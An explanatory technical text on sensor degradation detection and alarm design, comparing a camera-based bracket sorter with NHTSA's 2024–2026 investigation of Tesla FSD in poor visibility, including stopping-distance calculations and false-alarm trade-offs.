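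The second rule causes far less unnecessary braking, but in fog it makes the radar useless. A better system would use the second rule in clear air and ignore the camera when it is blind. To do this, even a system with radar needs reliable degradation detection, which means recognizing when its own sensing has become too poor to rely on.

For the bracket sorter, a second camera under the same dusty roof is a weak backup. An eddy-current probe would be stronger. It induces small electric currents in the metal and detects how a crack disturbs them, so dust and glare don't affect it. But it has to pass close to the surface, and the welder that disturbs the camera cable might also disturb the probe.

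### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. According to Newsday, Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, while other companies' autonomous vehicles also use lidar, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed as unnecessary.

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. This preliminary evaluation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

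On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters, explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that this step is required before the agency can seek a recall. Such an analysis usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one could run until September 2027. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's opening document for the analysis adds six recent incidents that may be related.

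In 2024 the alleged defect concerned whether the system reacted properly to poor visibility, but it now concerns, more specifically, whether FSD's degradation detection recognizes the problem and warns the driver. Tesla introduced that detection in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

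This is serious evidence that the warnings can fail, but it doesn't show how often they do. NHTSA selected these cases because a crash had happened, and drives where FSD warned in time don't produce crash reports. The agency also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

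#### Tesla's side

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It would probably not have changed the other six.

Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network works from raw sensor readings instead of a processed image. This could preserve detail that an image signal processor would discard, but it could not restore overexposed pixels or remove the shot noise from scattered sunlight. Eliminating the effects of glare also would not help much in thick fog, where little light from the car ahead reaches the camera. In March 2026 the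 agency did not know when Tesla had released the update to the degradation detection or which cars had it.

#### The July 2026 request

The letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests. Several go straight to the trade-offs that anyone building such an alarm has to make:

- how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- how many correct and false alarms two versions of its visibility check produced, and at what threshold
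- what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real problems
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us"

The title of that last document only hints at its contents. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

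In the letter, the agency also asks about public statements, such as a post by Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". These matter for the handover because a driver who believes FSD can handle fog has less reason to watch for it. The agency says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for taking over.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting, the radar document and false braking. The answers about timing and the colour of the alert were still due in August. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a published reply, a recall or a decision to close the case. NHTSA has not established a defect.

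### A timing budget

For each kind of poor visibility that makes FSD hand over control, the July letter asks for four intervals:

1. From when the condition comes into view to when the system recognizes it
2. From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
3. From first detection to the alert
4. From the alert to disengagement

The second and third intervals overlap, so adding all four would count some time twice. The fourth should be at least as long as the driver's reaction time, because otherwise nobody is controlling the car for a moment.

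A car at speed *v* that takes *t* seconds to begin braking, and then slows at a rate *a*, needs a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The values here are assumptions: a speed of 30 m/s, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², which needs a good, dry road. The car covers 45 metres before the brakes act and 64 metres while they do, so it stops in about 109 metres. Every additional second of delay adds 30 metres:

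| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Condition appears, system recognizes it | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| System alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver reacts | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 7.3 s | 154 m |

An alert one second before impact doesn't help a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react, because the car hits the obstacle at full speed before the driver can brake.

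Suppose the fog limits visibility to 60 metres and a stationary car comes into view at that distance. An attentive driver at 30 m/s uses up 45 metres reacting, brakes over the last 15, and still hits the car at 26 m/s. To avoid the crash, the driver has to be going slower before the obstacle appears. Solving the formula for the speed at which the car can stop within a visible distance *D* gives

$$v_{\max}=a\left(\sqrt{t^2+\frac{2D}{a}}-t\right)$$

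For 60 metres, the highest safe speed is about 20 m/s, or 73 km/h. It falls to about 15 m/s if the delay before braking doubles to 3 seconds, and to about 17 m/s with the 1.5-second delay on a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s². A driver who has been looking away could need much longer than 1.5 seconds to react, and the July letter requests Tesla's own research on reaction times.

A visibility alarm therefore has to go off as the fog thickens, while the road ahead may still be empty. Braking gently at 3 m/s², so that traffic behind can follow, a car needs 83 metres to slow from 30 to 20 m/s. With the delays in the table, a car whose driver waits for the alert travels 173 metres after the condition appears before it has slowed to 20 m/s. If the car starts slowing by itself as soon as it recognizes the condition, that distance falls to 113 metres. In its notes for FSD version 15, which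 纯电星球News (2026) reposted that November in *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍*, Tesla promises more natural speed control in bad weather. The notes don't include how early the car slows, which matters more than how natural it feels.

### Deadlines on the conveyor

Suppose the bracket sorter's belt moves at half a metre a second and the air jet sits half a metre beyond the camera's view. The computer then has one second after the last frame of a doubtful bracket to reject it. If the computer crashes, the jet never fires and every bracket goes into the good bin. It would be safer for the jet to blow sound brackets into the good bin and for everything else to drop into the reject bin. A crash or a loss of air pressure would then send every bracket to the reject bin. The drawback is that the jet would have to fire about twice a second.

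Alarms that build up slowly come too late for the jet. In the earlier example, the test needed about 14 known cracked brackets to detect the dusty lens. If a worker puts one on the belt every half hour, that takes seven hours. About 50,000 brackets pass in that time, about 500 of them cracked, and the sorter misses around 200 of the cracked ones. The factory can still catch all of these if it keeps the day's output in the hall until the test has passed, but a car has no comparable way to correct its earlier mistakes.

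Stopping the belt is safe as long as the machines that feed it stop too, so whether to stop it depends mostly on cost. If lost production costs €20 a minute, a five-minute stop for cleaning costs €100. Errors cost €1,346 an hour more with the dusty lens than with the clean one, or about €22 a minute, so the stop pays for itself within five minutes of the belt restarting.

The alternative is to keep the belt running and send every bracket to the reject bin for checking. At two brackets a second and €1 each, this costs €100 in 50 seconds, as much as the whole stop, so it suits interference that lasts only a few seconds. For dust, the sorter should try a puff of air first, then stop the belt if the reading from the black patch is still too high. The level for restarting should be well below the level for stopping, say 15 against 40, or the belt will keep stopping and starting when the reading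 hovers near the limit.

### When people stop believing the alarm

False stops cost the factory money, but they do more damage by changing how workers behave. In the earlier example, only about 16% of the detector's alarms were right, so a worker who walks over to the camera finds nothing wrong on about five visits out of six. After a few weeks, the worker may finish another job before checking, or silence the buzzer.

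What counts is the share of real faults that end in action, which is the share the detector catches multiplied by the share of its alarms that people follow up. As an illustration:

| | Faults caught | Alarms followed up | Faults acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive detector, many false alarms | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Stricter detector, few false alarms | 80% | 95% | 76% |

The detector that looks worse in a laboratory test does better in the hall. The follow-up rates here are invented, and developers would have to measure the real ones by recording how often and how quickly workers respond.

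A stricter alarm usually has to wait for more evidence, which leaves less time to act. Requiring 30 flagged frames in a row takes a second. That delay is easily acceptable on the belt, but on the road the car travels another 30 metres. A yellow message without a chime makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver looking out of the side window may miss a real one. Tesla's reasons for that change are not public, so nobody outside the company can judge whether it tested the effect on drivers.

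One way to reduce the conflict is to let the machine respond without alerting anyone when an unnecessary response would do little harm. A puff of air at the lens can have a sensitive threshold for this reason. A car can ease off the accelerator at the first sign of haze, if it slows gently enough for the traffic behind. The buzzer and the chime then sound only for faults that need a person, and the message should include the action needed. Workers respond faster to "Wipe the camera cover" than to "image quality low", and a worker who finds dust on the cover has a reason to believe the next alarm.
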